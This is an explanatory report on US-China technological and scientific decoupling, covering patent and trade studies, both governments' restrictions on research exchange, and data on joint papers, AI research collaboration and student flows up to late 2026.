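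The integration was always shallow, however. Decoupling between the United States and China averaged 0.93, compared with 0.51 between the United States and the European Union, and it was higher in newer fields such as neural networks, cloud computing and self-driving cars than in older ones. The two countries' inventors were mostly working apart well before Washington began to restrict chips, so policy did not cause all of the separation that people now blame on it.

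Han and colleagues also followed each technology field from year to year. Decoupling tended to rise the year after China's dependence was low, and dependence tended to rise two years after decoupling was high. Their explanation is that Chinese firms learn from abroad until they can manage alone, turn inward, and then fall behind when a new wave of technology arrives elsewhere. The timing alone can't prove that decoupling causes the later dependence, but it gives Chinese officials who seek self-reliance a reason for caution.

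Separation deprives firms of foreign ideas, but it also shelters them from foreign rivals and forces them to invent what they can't copy. After decoupling rose in their fields, Chinese firms took out more patents, but their productivity and market value fell. Han and colleagues describe this as the cost of "reinventing the wheel". Patent counts alone would therefore make the policy look like a success for China. The effects on American firms were much smaller, presumably because the United States still led in most fields.

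Government policies did not always have the expected effect. In 2012 China launched a programme for "strategic emerging industries", which American officials regarded as a drive to replace foreign technology. Han and colleagues associate it with closer technological integration and less Chinese dependence. Subsidised firms in the chosen fields patented less but had higher productivity and market value. The United States imposed sanctions through the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. By 2019 these had not led to decoupling in the targeted fields. The affected Chinese firms patented somewhat less and became somewhat less efficient, but they gained market value, perhaps because the Chinese government helped them.

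These findings all rely on data that end in 2019, before the chip controls and the high tariffs of 2025, so they can't show the effects of either. Patent examiners in both countries also search foreign patents for earlier inventions, so a citation doesn't prove that the inventor learned anything from the cited patent.

### Estimates of the economic cost

A full separation hasn't happened, so economists have to simulate its cost. *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (Cerdeiro, Mano and colleagues, 2021), written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), uses a model of the world economy to simulate several scenarios. They differ in which technology hubs start the break and in whether other countries remain free to deal with everyone or have to align with the hub they trade with most.

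Every hub lost GDP in every scenario. Losses were largest when other countries had to align, and many economies lost about 5 percent of GDP. Some smaller countries that traded mainly with one hub gained because they faced less competition. Helge Berger, then head of the IMF's China mission, put the cost of technological decoupling at roughly ten times that of the trade tariffs, according to Caixin's *IMF's Berger Warns China Tech Decoupling Would Hurt Global Economy* (2021). He attributed this to what countries lose when they "stop exchanging knowledge".

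The 5 percent estimate is for a far more complete break than has happened so far. If Bonadio and colleagues are right that half the world's countries had joined neither bloc by 2023, the worst assumption in the IMF scenarios, that countries are forced to choose a side, had not come true. The new American licence rules for chips in Southeast Asia do push in that direction, at least for one product.

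### When a trade break is also a break in learning

In most trade models, a conflict causes small losses because buyers and sellers can usually find other partners. *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (Góes and Bekkers, 2022), a study for the World Trade Organization, adds the assumption that producers also learn from the goods they buy. A factory that imports an advanced machine tool, for example, gets some idea of what the best engineers abroad can do. In the model, how much an industry learns from a foreign country depends on the share of its costs that goes on inputs from that country. When a trade barrier pushes a firm towards a worse supplier, the firm pays more now and learns less from its inputs later.

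Góes and Bekkers split the world into an eastern and a western bloc according to how similar countries' foreign policies were, then modeled a break in trade between the blocs in two ways. One was a rise in tariffs, which a government collects and can spend. The other was a rise in "iceberg costs," which treat part of every cargo as if it melted on the way, so nobody receives the lost value. Welfare (roughly, what people can afford to consume) fell by up to 12 percent in some regions. The losses were substantially smaller when they removed the spread of ideas from the model.

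A small drag on growth will exceed a one-off loss if it lasts long enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trade break costs a country 1 percent of its income at once and also slows its growth from 3 percent a year to 2.7 percent because its firms learn less. After twenty years its income is about 6.6 percent lower than it would have been, compared with 1 percent lower without the slower growth. The countries with the most to learn would probably lose the most.

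This makes economic and intellectual decoupling hard to separate. If ideas spread through imports, part of the harm from a trade war is lost knowledge, even if every student gets a visa and every joint paper goes ahead. Someone who compares the 12 percent with the harm from lost research ties and concludes that trade matters more has counted a good deal of lost learning as a trade loss. The opposite error is to blame lost contact between researchers for a slowdown that a ban on equipment caused.

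The result depends heavily on the assumption that ideas spread through imports. Góes and Bekkers do not include students, journals or visiting engineers as separate routes for ideas. Countries that trade heavily also tend to exchange many people, as China and the United States did, so import shares may partly stand in for contact between people. If so, the model overstates the damage from a tariff that does not affect student exchange and leaves out the damage from a visa ban.

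How much learning is lost also depends on which goods stop crossing the border. An American retailer learns little from a container of Chinese toys, so the September agreement could raise trade by billions of dollars and restore almost no learning. A carmaker that buys Chinese batteries may learn a lot, and a Chinese chipmaker certainly learns from advanced foreign equipment. A small volume of trade in such goods could therefore transfer much of the knowledge, so "small yard" controls may do more harm than their share of trade suggests, even if they cover few products. For a government that wants to slow its rival's learning, this loss of learning is the purpose of the controls.

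### Which country loses more

In 2022, Peking University researchers working under Wang Jisi, one of China's best-known scholars of the United States, compared the two countries in information technology, artificial intelligence and aerospace. They expected China to lose more from technological decoupling. Their judgement carries some weight because it was unwelcome in a country whose leaders promote self-reliance. It also fits Han and colleagues' study of companies, which found that decoupling hurt the productivity of Chinese firms and had little effect on that of American firms.

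Beijing's mineral controls helped make Washington back down in 2025, The Straits Times reported, so China can evidently impose heavy costs at short notice. That gives it bargaining power, but it could still be the poorer of the two after ten years apart. American buyers can look for gallium elsewhere, although they may need years because China produces 99 percent of it. Chinese firms would have to keep up with every new wave of technology largely on their own, and in the past their dependence on American inventions tended to grow again about two years after a field decoupled.

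## What have the two governments done to limit research exchange?

The United States has restricted research exchange mainly through visas and the conditions it attaches to government grants. China has relied on laws about data and state secrets, and on its authority over state-run universities. Institutions in both countries have also dropped ties that no rule prohibited.

### The Wolf Amendment

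The Wolf Amendment, the oldest of the current American bans, keeps NASA and the White House science office from working bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies. It also forbids NASA to host official Chinese visitors. Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia, wrote it into a spending law, and Congress has kept renewing it since.

The amendment allows some cooperation. NASA scientists can work with Chinese scientists on multinational projects. NASA can also take part in a bilateral activity if it first certifies to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that the work will not leak sensitive technology or involve officials responsible for human rights abuses. In 2023 it used this procedure so that American scientists could apply to study lunar soil from China's Chang'e 5 mission. Such cases are rare, partly because of the paperwork. Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions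 on International Research*, cites an analysis that found the process "heavily discourages NASA leadership from proposing US-China projects".

Officials have also read the ban too broadly. In 2013 managers at a NASA research centre in California turned away Chinese scientists who had applied to attend a conference on planets around other stars. Wolf wrote to the agency that his amendment did not cover individuals attending such a meeting. NASA reversed the decision only after prominent astronomers threatened a boycott.

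### Prosecutions, disclosure and letters from the NIH

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018, making it a Justice Department priority to pursue economic espionage under existing laws. In many of its academic cases, prosecutors charged professors with fraud or false statements for hiding Chinese posts or money from the agencies that funded them. They seldom charged professors with passing on secrets.

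Prosecutions under the US Justice Department's China Initiative had mixed results. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber in December 2021 of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the initiative in February 2022, saying that it had created a perception of bias, though prosecutors can still bring the same charges. The House voted in 2024 to recreate it, but the bill did not become law.

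The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ran a less publicized campaign that affected more scientists. In August 2018 its director warned thousands of institutions about undisclosed foreign support, and its staff then wrote to universities about roughly 250 named scientists, most of whom had ties to China. NIH could suspend a grant or bar someone from applying, but the universities decided whether to dismiss the scientists.

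Congress and the White House have since made the disclosure rules stricter. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 told agencies to standardise what researchers must report, and a 2022 law barred people on federal research grants from joining foreign talent programmes that the government considers malign. Universities must also report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year. National Law Review's *Section 117 Enforcement for Colleges and Universities* calls the law behind this duty "fundamentally a reporting statute", though it is often mistaken for a restriction. It does not forbid universities to take the money. EdexLive's *US flags $900 million in university funding from countries of concern* reports that they accepted about that amount from such countries, including China, Russia and North Korea, in the year to July 2026.

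Since April 2025, the NIH has barred scientists in China and five other countries from 21 biomedical databases, which hold records on genetic variation, cancer and degenerative brain disease, according to UDN's *美國家科學基金新規 可能大範圍衝擊中美學術合作*.

### Visas and the narrower science agreement

In 2018 the State Department shortened visas to one year for Chinese graduate students in fields such as robotics and aviation. President Trump went further in May 2020 with Proclamation 10043, which bars Chinese graduate students and visiting researchers who have studied at, worked for or taken money from an organisation that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian research for its armed forces. It exempts undergraduates. The government never published its list of the universities covered, so applicants could not check whether their degree would count against them. President Biden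 kept the proclamation.

Some announcements have had less effect than the rules. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields, but within weeks Trump said Chinese students were welcome. Judges have blocked other changes, which applied to all foreign students. On 16 November 2026 a federal judge ruled against a four-year limit on how long students and postdoctoral researchers could stay, and the next day another judge stopped the administration from narrowing a work permit scheme, according to UA.News' *Foreign graduate enrollment in US fell by up to 15%*.

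The two governments renewed the 1979 Science and Technology Agreement for five years on 13 December 2024, but in a reduced form. It had lapsed that August after two six-month extensions. According to the State Department, the new text covers only basic research between government agencies and excludes critical and emerging technologies. It adds terms on the safety of researchers and equal access to data, a procedure for disputes, and a way to end the agreement if one side breaks its commitments. The agreement never governed projects that professors arrange among themselves, so the narrower text did not make those illegal.

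### Three wider bans

In 2026 American officials and lawmakers drafted three much broader bans, none of which had taken effect by 5 December. In May the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed one in a rewrite of the rules for all federal grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced another, for people on its grants, in a letter to researchers dated 8 July, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. The third is a bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (SIRA), which exists as a 2026 House draft and as S. 4525 in the Senate.

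| | NSF policy | OMB rule | SIRA (House draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money covered | NSF awards | All federal grants and similar awards | All federal research awards |
| Partners covered | Organisations on named US government lists, and their employees | Whole countries, including China, and other restricted entities | Organisations on 14 named lists or any similar list, and people associated with them |
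| Exceptions | International conferences and open, reciprocal exchanges | Where a law expressly allows the work or a political appointee approves it | Case-by-case waivers, which the agency must report to Congress |
| Status on 5 December 2026 | Revised draft | Proposal, which Congress has blocked through 11 December | Not passed; the Senate bill went to committee in May |

Suppose a chemist in Ohio leads a project on an NSF grant and wants to write a paper with a colleague at Nanjing University, which is on one of the lists. Under the NSF policy, she could not use the grant for the joint work. She could pay for it with other money, but she could not hold a post at Nanjing or take its funding while the grant lasted. The House draft of SIRA would also bar federal money for the joint work, but it would not stop her from holding a post at Nanjing unrelated to her grant. If the colleague worked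 at Peking University, which UDN reported was on none of the lists in July, neither ban would apply, but the OMB rule would, because it covers all of China.

News reports have sometimes blurred this difference. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, *Science* reported that the NSF policy would end work with "nearly all Chinese research institutions". But Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities were also unlisted in July, so some of the strongest Chinese partners would have remained available. The lists do change. UDN counted Fudan University in Shanghai as unlisted in July, but it was on the Pentagon's list by October.

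Another objection is that NSF uses lists that other agencies drew up for other purposes. One restricts who can supply the American military, and another keeps certain telecoms products off the American market. Neither restricts civilian research, as *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026) pointed out in Science and Technology Daily. The Chinese government owns the newspaper, but the article is right about what the lists do.

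NSF had previously weighed such partnerships case by case, asking universities to reduce the risks. In its July letter, NSF called that approach insufficient but did not say what counts as collaboration. The University of Kentucky warned its researchers that co-authorship might count. Under SIRA's House draft, collaboration includes co-authorship, data sharing, joint laboratories and joint supervision of students.

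NSF published a revised draft of its grant rules in October, after more than 3,000 comments on the first one. FASEB (2026), a federation of American biology societies, said in its comments that the revision ties the ban to named lists and protects attendance at international conferences. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reported on 4 December that other research groups still think the revision could discourage useful partnerships and burden universities.

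### The budget office rule

OMB presented its rule as an extension of the Wolf Amendment, and Mondaq's *OMB Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Federal Assistance Regulations* (2026) describes it the same way, but Zhang found little resemblance between the two. The Wolf Amendment covers only two agencies' bilateral work with China, whereas the OMB rule would forbid spending grant money on "bilateral or multilateral collaborations, agreements, programs, or activities" with any covered country, as quoted in Science|Business' *New conditions on US federal research funding*.

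The word "multilateral" matters most in physics, where a single experiment can have more than a thousand partners. The advocacy group Stand Up for Science argued that one Chinese researcher in a consortium could force every American on a federal grant to leave it, since the other countries would be unlikely to expel the Chinese member to keep the Americans. Zhang reported that the rule could also cut off grants to Americans who work at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The number of such cases would depend on how freely political appointees granted exceptions.

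Stand Up for Science also argued that the new limits would disqualify federally funded work from the fundamental research exclusion, which exempts research intended for open publication from export controls. The exclusion depends on the freedom to share results. Without it, universities might need export licences for discussions that now need none. This is an opponent's interpretation of the rule, and OMB could remove the risk by adding a sentence to the final text.

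OMB wanted the rule to take effect on 1 October, but Congress blocked it with a clause in a stopgap spending law that Trump signed on 2 September, according to Nonprofit Brief's *OMB Grant Rule Freeze Signed Into Law* (2026). The clause bars OMB from issuing this rule or a similar one through 11 December. Some accounts wrongly give that as the rule's start date, but OMB would still have to publish a final version. Scientific societies have asked Congress to extend the block. AIBS, an association of American biologists, warns in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* that other agencies are already writing parts of the proposal into their own policies. NSF, however, has dropped its plan to follow the proposal for now, according to van Deelen's *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026).

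SIRA's main advocate, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, tried a harsher version in 2025. Moolenaar (2025), *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, would have denied grants to researchers whose collaborators had ties to a "hostile foreign entity". The House passed it inside the annual defence bill, and the Association of American Universities (AAU) complained that no committee had debated it. Congress left it out of the final law. In October 2026 Moolenaar's committee was still urging Congress to pass SIRA, and it released more than 700 pages of records on undisclosed Chinese posts and payments to support its case, according to The Tribune's *US House Committee urges passage of SIRA Act*.

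### Ties that no rule required universities to cut

In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign research ties or risk losing federal money. Under Section 1286 of a 2018 defence law, it keeps a list of 130 foreign organisations that it considers security risks, most of them Chinese. By October the audits had led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to The Korea Times' *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push* (2026).

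In an announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*, the Pentagon counted "precautionary terminations" of ties with organisations that were not on the list, and praised universities that did more than the minimum. Officials also raised concerns with Drake University in Iowa about a joint degree with Qingdao University, which Drake said was not on the list. Southern Illinois University at first saw no need to end an agreement with Shenyang Aerospace University, which had recently been added to the list, but did so when the department insisted.

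Such decisions are hard to classify as voluntary or compulsory. No law ordered Virginia Tech to close its joint undergraduate programme with Xidian University. In 2025 it had decided to run the programme down by 2029, but under the Pentagon's audit it brought the closure forward to the end of the current academic year. Congress can also apply such pressure without passing a law. UDN reported that eight of nine joint institutes that House committees investigated have closed, including one that the University of California, Berkeley, ran with Tsinghua in Shenzhen.

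Universities have also begun to comply with rules before they take effect. Kentucky told its researchers to have their foreign partners screened in case the NSF ban began on 1 October, but it did not. Some NIH grantees said the agency had asked them to remove papers with foreign co-authors from their progress reports, according to R&D World, even where the co-author might have been a visiting student or moved abroad after finishing the work. Cole Donovan, a former White House science official now at Stand Up for Science, told Zhang that universities would probably respond to the OMB rule in the same way, limiting their own foreign ties and asking for exceptions only when they had to.

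Some of the new bans may come too late to change much. Unnamed scholars at listed Chinese universities told Global Times for *New US policy seeks to restrict research collaboration with China* that their work with American institutions had dwindled after earlier listings and had largely stopped. Virginia Tech similarly said it had ended active work with Shandong University in 2019, seven years before the Pentagon listed Shandong.

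### China's controls on data and documents

Beijing restricts the export of data, though it has no general ban on joint research with American universities. Rules issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, in 2018 require government-funded scientists to give their data to their own institution before sending it abroad with a paper for a foreign journal. The Data Security Law of 2021 created a category of "important data", which an organisation may export only after a security assessment by the internet regulator. The law did not define the category precisely, so a laboratory could not easily tell whether its soil measurements or traffic records belonged in it.

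Regulators eased this in March 2024. They exempted data produced through academic cooperation if it contains no personal information or important data, and said that organisations need not treat data as important unless officials have told them it is or published a notice saying so. The formal rules for scientists are therefore looser than in 2022, though a cautious university may still act as if they were not.

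Biology has the strictest rules. Under regulations in force since July 2019, foreign organisations may not collect or store Chinese genetic samples or take them abroad. They can study these samples only with a Chinese partner, and usually need government approval. The NIH database ban is roughly the American equivalent. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has also limited bulk transfers of Americans' genetic and health data to China, with an exemption for federally funded research. A geneticist who wants to compare the two populations now has to comply with both countries' rules.

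For scholars who study China, the larger loss has been access to documents. In April 2023 CNKI, the country's main academic database, cut off many foreign subscribers from its dissertations, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and census data, citing the new data rules. Journal articles remained available. No law had named dissertations as a security risk, but CNKI had good reason to be careful because regulators had been investigating it since the previous year.

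China's archives show the same gap between law and practice. The Foreign Ministry opened thousands of early files to historians from 2004 but withdrew most of them about a decade later. A revision of the Archives Law that took effect in 2021 shortened the usual wait before files open to the public from 30 years to 25. But archivists can refuse any file that touches on national security or interests, so the shorter wait does not guarantee access.

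### Espionage, travel and independent scholarship

China broadened its Counter-Espionage Law in 2023. The earlier law dealt mainly with state secrets and intelligence, while the revised one also covers "documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests, without defining those interests. It also allows officials to inspect electronic devices and stop suspects from leaving the country. An American sociologist who interviews local officials can't be certain which notes are safe to carry home. The law does not forbid the interviews, and few foreign academics have been charged, but visiting researchers have to consider a small risk of very serious consequences.

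Since 2017, a separate Chinese law has required foreign non-profit organisations to register with the police and find an official sponsor. Exchanges between universities fall under other rules, so the law mainly affects the foundations and associations that used to pay for them.

Both governments have discouraged their own citizens from traveling to the other country. Until November 2024, the State Department advised Americans to reconsider travel to mainland China. It then lowered the warning to "exercise increased caution". China's education ministry warned students in 2019 about American visa refusals and delays, and in April 2025 about a bill in Ohio that would restrict ties with Chinese universities. These warnings were not binding, but Chinese academics work for state institutions and generally need their employer's permission to go abroad, so officials can discourage a trip without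 publishing anything. In early 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

China has also tried to make its scholarship less dependent on foreign approval. In 2020 the science ministry discouraged institutions from judging scientists by how many papers they had in international indexes, and said that at least a third of the papers a researcher submits as representative work should come from Chinese journals. The change was partly meant to curb the many weak papers written for bonuses, which many foreign scientists would welcome. In 2022 Xi called for an "independent knowledge system" in the social sciences, with concepts drawn from China's own experience. His call does not stop anyone from reading or citing foreign work, but it makes a career built on American methods and journals a less certain route to promotion.

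Beijing has meanwhile made it easier for foreign scientists to come. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa, which lets young foreigners with science and technology degrees enter without a job offer.

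## How far have the two research communities actually separated?

By one count, scientists in the two countries now write a fifth fewer papers together than in 2017, but by another the number was still rising in 2021. Both can be right because they cover different fields and years. Even within a single field, the result depends on what the number of joint papers is divided by.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that China publishes 100,000 papers in a year, 10,000 of them with Americans, while the United States publishes 200,000 and the whole world a million. Ten years later China publishes 300,000, the United States still publishes 200,000, the world publishes 1.5 million, and there are 15,000 joint papers. Joint papers have risen by half. They have fallen from 10 to 5 percent of Chinese output but grown from 5 to 7.5 percent of American output. One might also expect joint papers to grow in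 line with Chinese output times American output, divided by world output. By that rule they should have doubled to 20,000, so the actual number is a quarter lower than expected.

### Joint papers in all sciences

Across all sciences, the total number of papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers has fallen. Simon and Wagner count about 55,000 at the 2017 peak and about 45,000 in 2022. A second database, from the company Clarivate, shows a drop of nearly 20 percent between 2017 and 2024. If the two sources are comparable, most of the fall came before 2022 and the number has been fairly flat since, but this is a guess because they cover different journals.

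American scientists kept collaborating with researchers outside China. Between 2017 and 2024, their joint papers with the European Union grew by 21 percent, those with India nearly doubled, and those with Japan hardly changed.

Chinese scientists now do much more of their work without foreign partners. More than 35 percent of Chinese papers had a foreign co-author in 2000, but less than 18 percent did in 2023. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) reports that this share fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields examined. The drop was only 2.7 percentage points in engineering, but 11.5 in neuroscience and 17.3 in psychology. Restrictions aimed at sensitive technology should have reduced collaboration more in engineering than in psychology, so the paper attributes the decline mainly to the growth of China's own research system, where scientists can now find good partners.

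The argument works well against targeted rules as the cause of the decline, but less well against general causes, such as fear of investigation or pandemic border closures, which would have affected every field at once. Growth in China's domestic research also can't fully explain the American case. It lowers the share of joint papers by adding to the total, but it reduces their number only if Chinese scientists replace American partners with Chinese ones.

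Simon and Wagner see a more selective pattern in narrower topics. Over a decade, joint work on liver disease rose by 56 percent and on seismic imaging by 42 percent, while joint work on advanced neural network applications and on advanced wireless technology each fell by 54 percent. They conclude that the two countries are separating where the research is strategically sensitive. Some of their examples don't fit this conclusion well. Joint papers on a chemical method of water treatment, for instance, fell by 46 percent. Researchers everywhere can also lose interest in a topic over ten years, and a fall in joint papers is weaker evidence of separation when that happens.

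### What the countries' size predicts

Studies of AI research have treated the problem of size most carefully. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, collected about 2 million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, along with 1.2 million other papers that cite them. For each year they built a network of countries, weighting each link by the number of papers that researchers in the two countries wrote together. They built a second network for citations.

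The number of papers two countries write together is a poor guide to how close they are. In 2021 Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France, about 5 percent of its 3,630 international collaborations. Tunisia wrote only 52 with France, but these made up 15 percent of its 352 international collaborations. France therefore matters much more to Tunisian AI research than to Italian.

Gallo and colleagues therefore compared each link with what chance would produce. They took two totals for every country, its number of partner countries and its number of joint papers, and had a computer generate 500 networks a year that match those totals on average and are otherwise as random as possible. Averaging the 500 gives an expected number of joint papers for each pair. The spread around that average, the standard deviation, shows how much the number varies by luck. Each real link then gets a z-score:

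z = (actual joint papers − expected joint papers) ÷ standard deviation

A score of 0 means two countries work together as often as their totals imply, and a negative score means less often. Gallo and colleagues called a link significant if its score averaged more than 2 from 2017 to 2021. The United States had 46 such partners, spread over several continents, but China was not among them. China had 17, mostly neighbours or countries with old ties to it, such as Pakistan and Vietnam.

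That last result is less striking than it sounds. The formula for this kind of random network implies that, when two countries are expected to write many papers together, the standard deviation is about as large as the expected number. A score above 2 would therefore require roughly three times as many joint papers as expected, which two countries this large could hardly produce. Their score also can't fall much below −1, which would mean that they wrote nothing together. For large countries, a negative score is roughly the proportional shortfall, so −0.4 would mean about 40 percent fewer joint papers than expected.

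The trend is more informative. The score for the United States and China was below zero and fell further between 2000 and 2021, for both joint papers and citations. The raw counts of both kept rising over those years, but the score fell because the two countries' research grew faster than their ties. Since 2008 they have written more AI papers together, and cited each other more, than any other pair of countries. Two other ways of generating the random networks gave the same result.

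Gallo and colleagues infer that the two countries are "holding back" from working together, but their method can't establish this because its random networks don't account for distance, language or visa delays. They also found that the most productive European countries all drifted apart from one another while moving closer to smaller neighbours, and a technology war is not a plausible explanation for countries like Italy and France. Large research systems may tend to become hubs for smaller ones. Still, Britain and Germany both moved closer to the United States during those years, so large systems don't always drift apart.

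Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan moved closer to China and away from the United States. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both, so a technique that no longer travels directly from China to the United States might still arrive through a country such as Canada.

*Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 39 million papers from all fields, published between 2000 and 2022, to estimate how readily cities work together after adjusting for how much each city publishes and how far apart they are. The remaining preference for collaboration between the United States and China was close to zero and often negative, and it fell further from 2015. Americans' preference for working with other Americans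 began to rise in 2018. Scientists in other countries favoured the United States over China as a partner before 2010, but this preference gradually reversed afterwards.

The preference in Wu and colleagues' data began to fall in 2015, three years before the China Initiative began, and the AI scores had been falling since 2000, when both governments were promoting exchange. This timing makes it harder to blame policy for all of the separation.

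Gallo and colleagues add American citations of Chinese papers to Chinese citations of American ones, which hides the imbalance between them. Wu and colleagues count the two separately and confirm, in every group of disciplines, the National Science Foundation's finding that Americans seldom cite Chinese papers. Chinese papers cite American work far more often. By this measure, American researchers were already largely separate from Chinese science, so they could not reduce their reading of it by much.

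### When joint AI research peaked

The AI papers in Gallo and colleagues' study end in 2021, and other counts differ on whether joint work had begun to shrink by then. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, put the peak in 2019, with a slight decline afterwards. ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, found about 3 percent more joint papers in 2021 than in 2020. Two editions of Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, differ on the same year. One showed joint papers falling from above 10,000 to about 9,660, according to Feng's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war*. The 2023 edition showed a 2.1 percent rise, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026).

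One likely reason is that databases take time to add a year's papers, so early counts for the latest year are too low. Ray Perrault, who helped direct the AI Index, told Stanford HAI that he did not know whether the dip was a data lag, a temporary disruption or something more lasting. Databases also differ in which papers they classify as AI.

The most recent data come from a study by Marina Zhang, an innovation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, and three co-authors in China (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026). They analysed 1.4 million AI papers published from 2000 to 2025 and divided the period into four phases: a Western-led network until 2009, China's rise until 2016, peak collaboration from 2017 to 2021, and "strategic bifurcation" from 2022. Those dates fit a peak in 2019 or 2021 equally well. The dispute over the peak year concerns a few percent on what was probably a plateau,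 and it matters much less than the trend since.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* reports that the share of machine learning papers with authors in more than one country fell between 2020 and 2024, and attributes this to less collaboration between China and the United States. It also treats the 2.1 percent rise in joint AI papers as evidence of contraction, which is a stretch because the number of these papers had roughly quadrupled since 2010 and was still growing, though at the slowest rate in a decade.

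### Students and visiting scholars

Papers appear after the ties they record have formed, so the movement of people is a better sign of which ties will form next. That movement has fallen much more steeply in one direction than in the other. Most of the figures below come from Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026), and the latest come from Childs's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (2026).

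| Academic year | Chinese students in the US | American students in China |
|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | 369,548 | 11,639 |
| 2019/20 | 372,532 | 2,481 |
| 2021/22 | 290,086 | 211 |
| 2023/24 | 277,398 | 1,749 |
| 2025/26 | 254,458 | not yet published |

The number of Chinese students in the United States has fallen by 32 percent from its peak, and about 70 percent of that fall came in the first two years of the pandemic. By 2023/24, the number of American students in China had recovered to only 15 percent of its earlier level, and there were about 160 Chinese students in the United States for every American student in China, up from roughly thirty in 2017/18. According to Fan Chen's *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (2026), most of the Americans are undergraduates on short programmes, so few are likely to work in a Chinese laboratory.

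Open Doors counted 254,458 Chinese students in the United States in 2025/26, including 114,043 graduate students, 74,594 undergraduates and 61,545 people who had finished their courses and were working under a scheme called Optional Practical Training. In two years the number of undergraduates fell by 15 percent and the number of graduate students by 7 percent. Since undergraduates seldom do research, the fall in the total somewhat overstates the loss to science. The graduate figure, however, combines master's students with doctoral students, who matter far more to laboratories. Among foreign students of all nationalities, master's enrolment fell by 22 percent in 2025/26 while doctoral enrolment rose by 3 percent, according to Higher Ed Dive's *International student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26*.

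Student totals also respond slowly to visa policy, because most students in any year arrived in an earlier one. American consulates issued 40,034 student visas to Chinese applicants between May and August 2025, 34 percent fewer than in the same months of 2024, according to Caixin. Yet the number of Chinese students fell by only 4 percent that academic year. If visas stay at that level, the total will keep falling as the larger earlier groups graduate. A preliminary survey of 809 colleges in autumn 2026 found 15 percent fewer new foreign students than a year before, though it did not give a separate figure for Chinese students.

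The number of visiting scholars from China, by contrast, has risen. American institutions hosted 25,983 postdoctoral researchers, visiting professors and other academics from China in 2024/25, according to the Institute of International Education's *2025 International Scholars Annual Data Release* (2026). That was an increase of 11 percent, after a 20 percent rise the year before (Open Doors, 2025). Three quarters of scholars from all countries came mainly to do research, so those from China probably carry more tacit knowledge than a much larger number of undergraduates.

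The rise is partly a recovery from the pandemic, and the institute did not list China among the countries whose numbers had reached a record. The count also ended in June 2025, just before most of that summer's student visas were due and a year before the Pentagon told universities to audit their ties. It covers only scholars in the United States, so it does not show how many American academics still work in China.

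Wu and colleagues followed 8,179 researchers who moved country once, and compared them with similar researchers who stayed put. After a move, joint papers with colleagues in the old country dropped sharply and then levelled off, while those with colleagues in the new country kept growing. Citations changed little. Moving therefore seems to affect whom researchers work with more than who cites them, and a government that blocks such moves should expect to lose joint work well before it loses citations. The sample leaves out most students, because everyone in it had published for at least five years before moving.

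### Who leads the joint teams

The number of papers two countries write together can stay the same while the balance of leadership between them shifts. *China's Rising Leadership in Global Science* (Wu, Esposito and Evans, 2025) uses a machine-learning model to infer which authors led nearly six million papers by international teams. Chinese scientists had long been supporting members more often than leaders, but they closed much of that gap between 1990 and 2023. If the trend continues, Chinese and American scientists will supply equal numbers of leaders to their joint teams by 2027 or 2028.

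Much of that comes from the number of Chinese scientists. Adjusted for how many people each country contributes, the chance that a Chinese member leads the team has risen far more slowly and would take decades to reach parity. Leading a team is also different from being first author, and Chinese scientists had overtaken Americans in first authorship by 2012. In many laboratories the doctoral student who ran the experiments is listed first and the professor who designed the project last, so China could supply most of the first authors while Americans still chose the questions.

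Because of this shift, an American who drops a Chinese partner today is increasingly likely to lose her place in a project that someone in China designed and runs. In 2000, she would usually have lost a junior collaborator.

### Work that leaves no record

Part of the measured decline in joint papers may come from a change in how scientists list their affiliations. The number of researchers who listed both an American and a Chinese institution on their papers fell by more than 20 percent between 2019 and 2021, according to Scientific American. When such a researcher gives up the second post, their solo papers stop counting as joint, even though no two people have stopped working together. The same happens when a scientist keeps the post but stops listing it.

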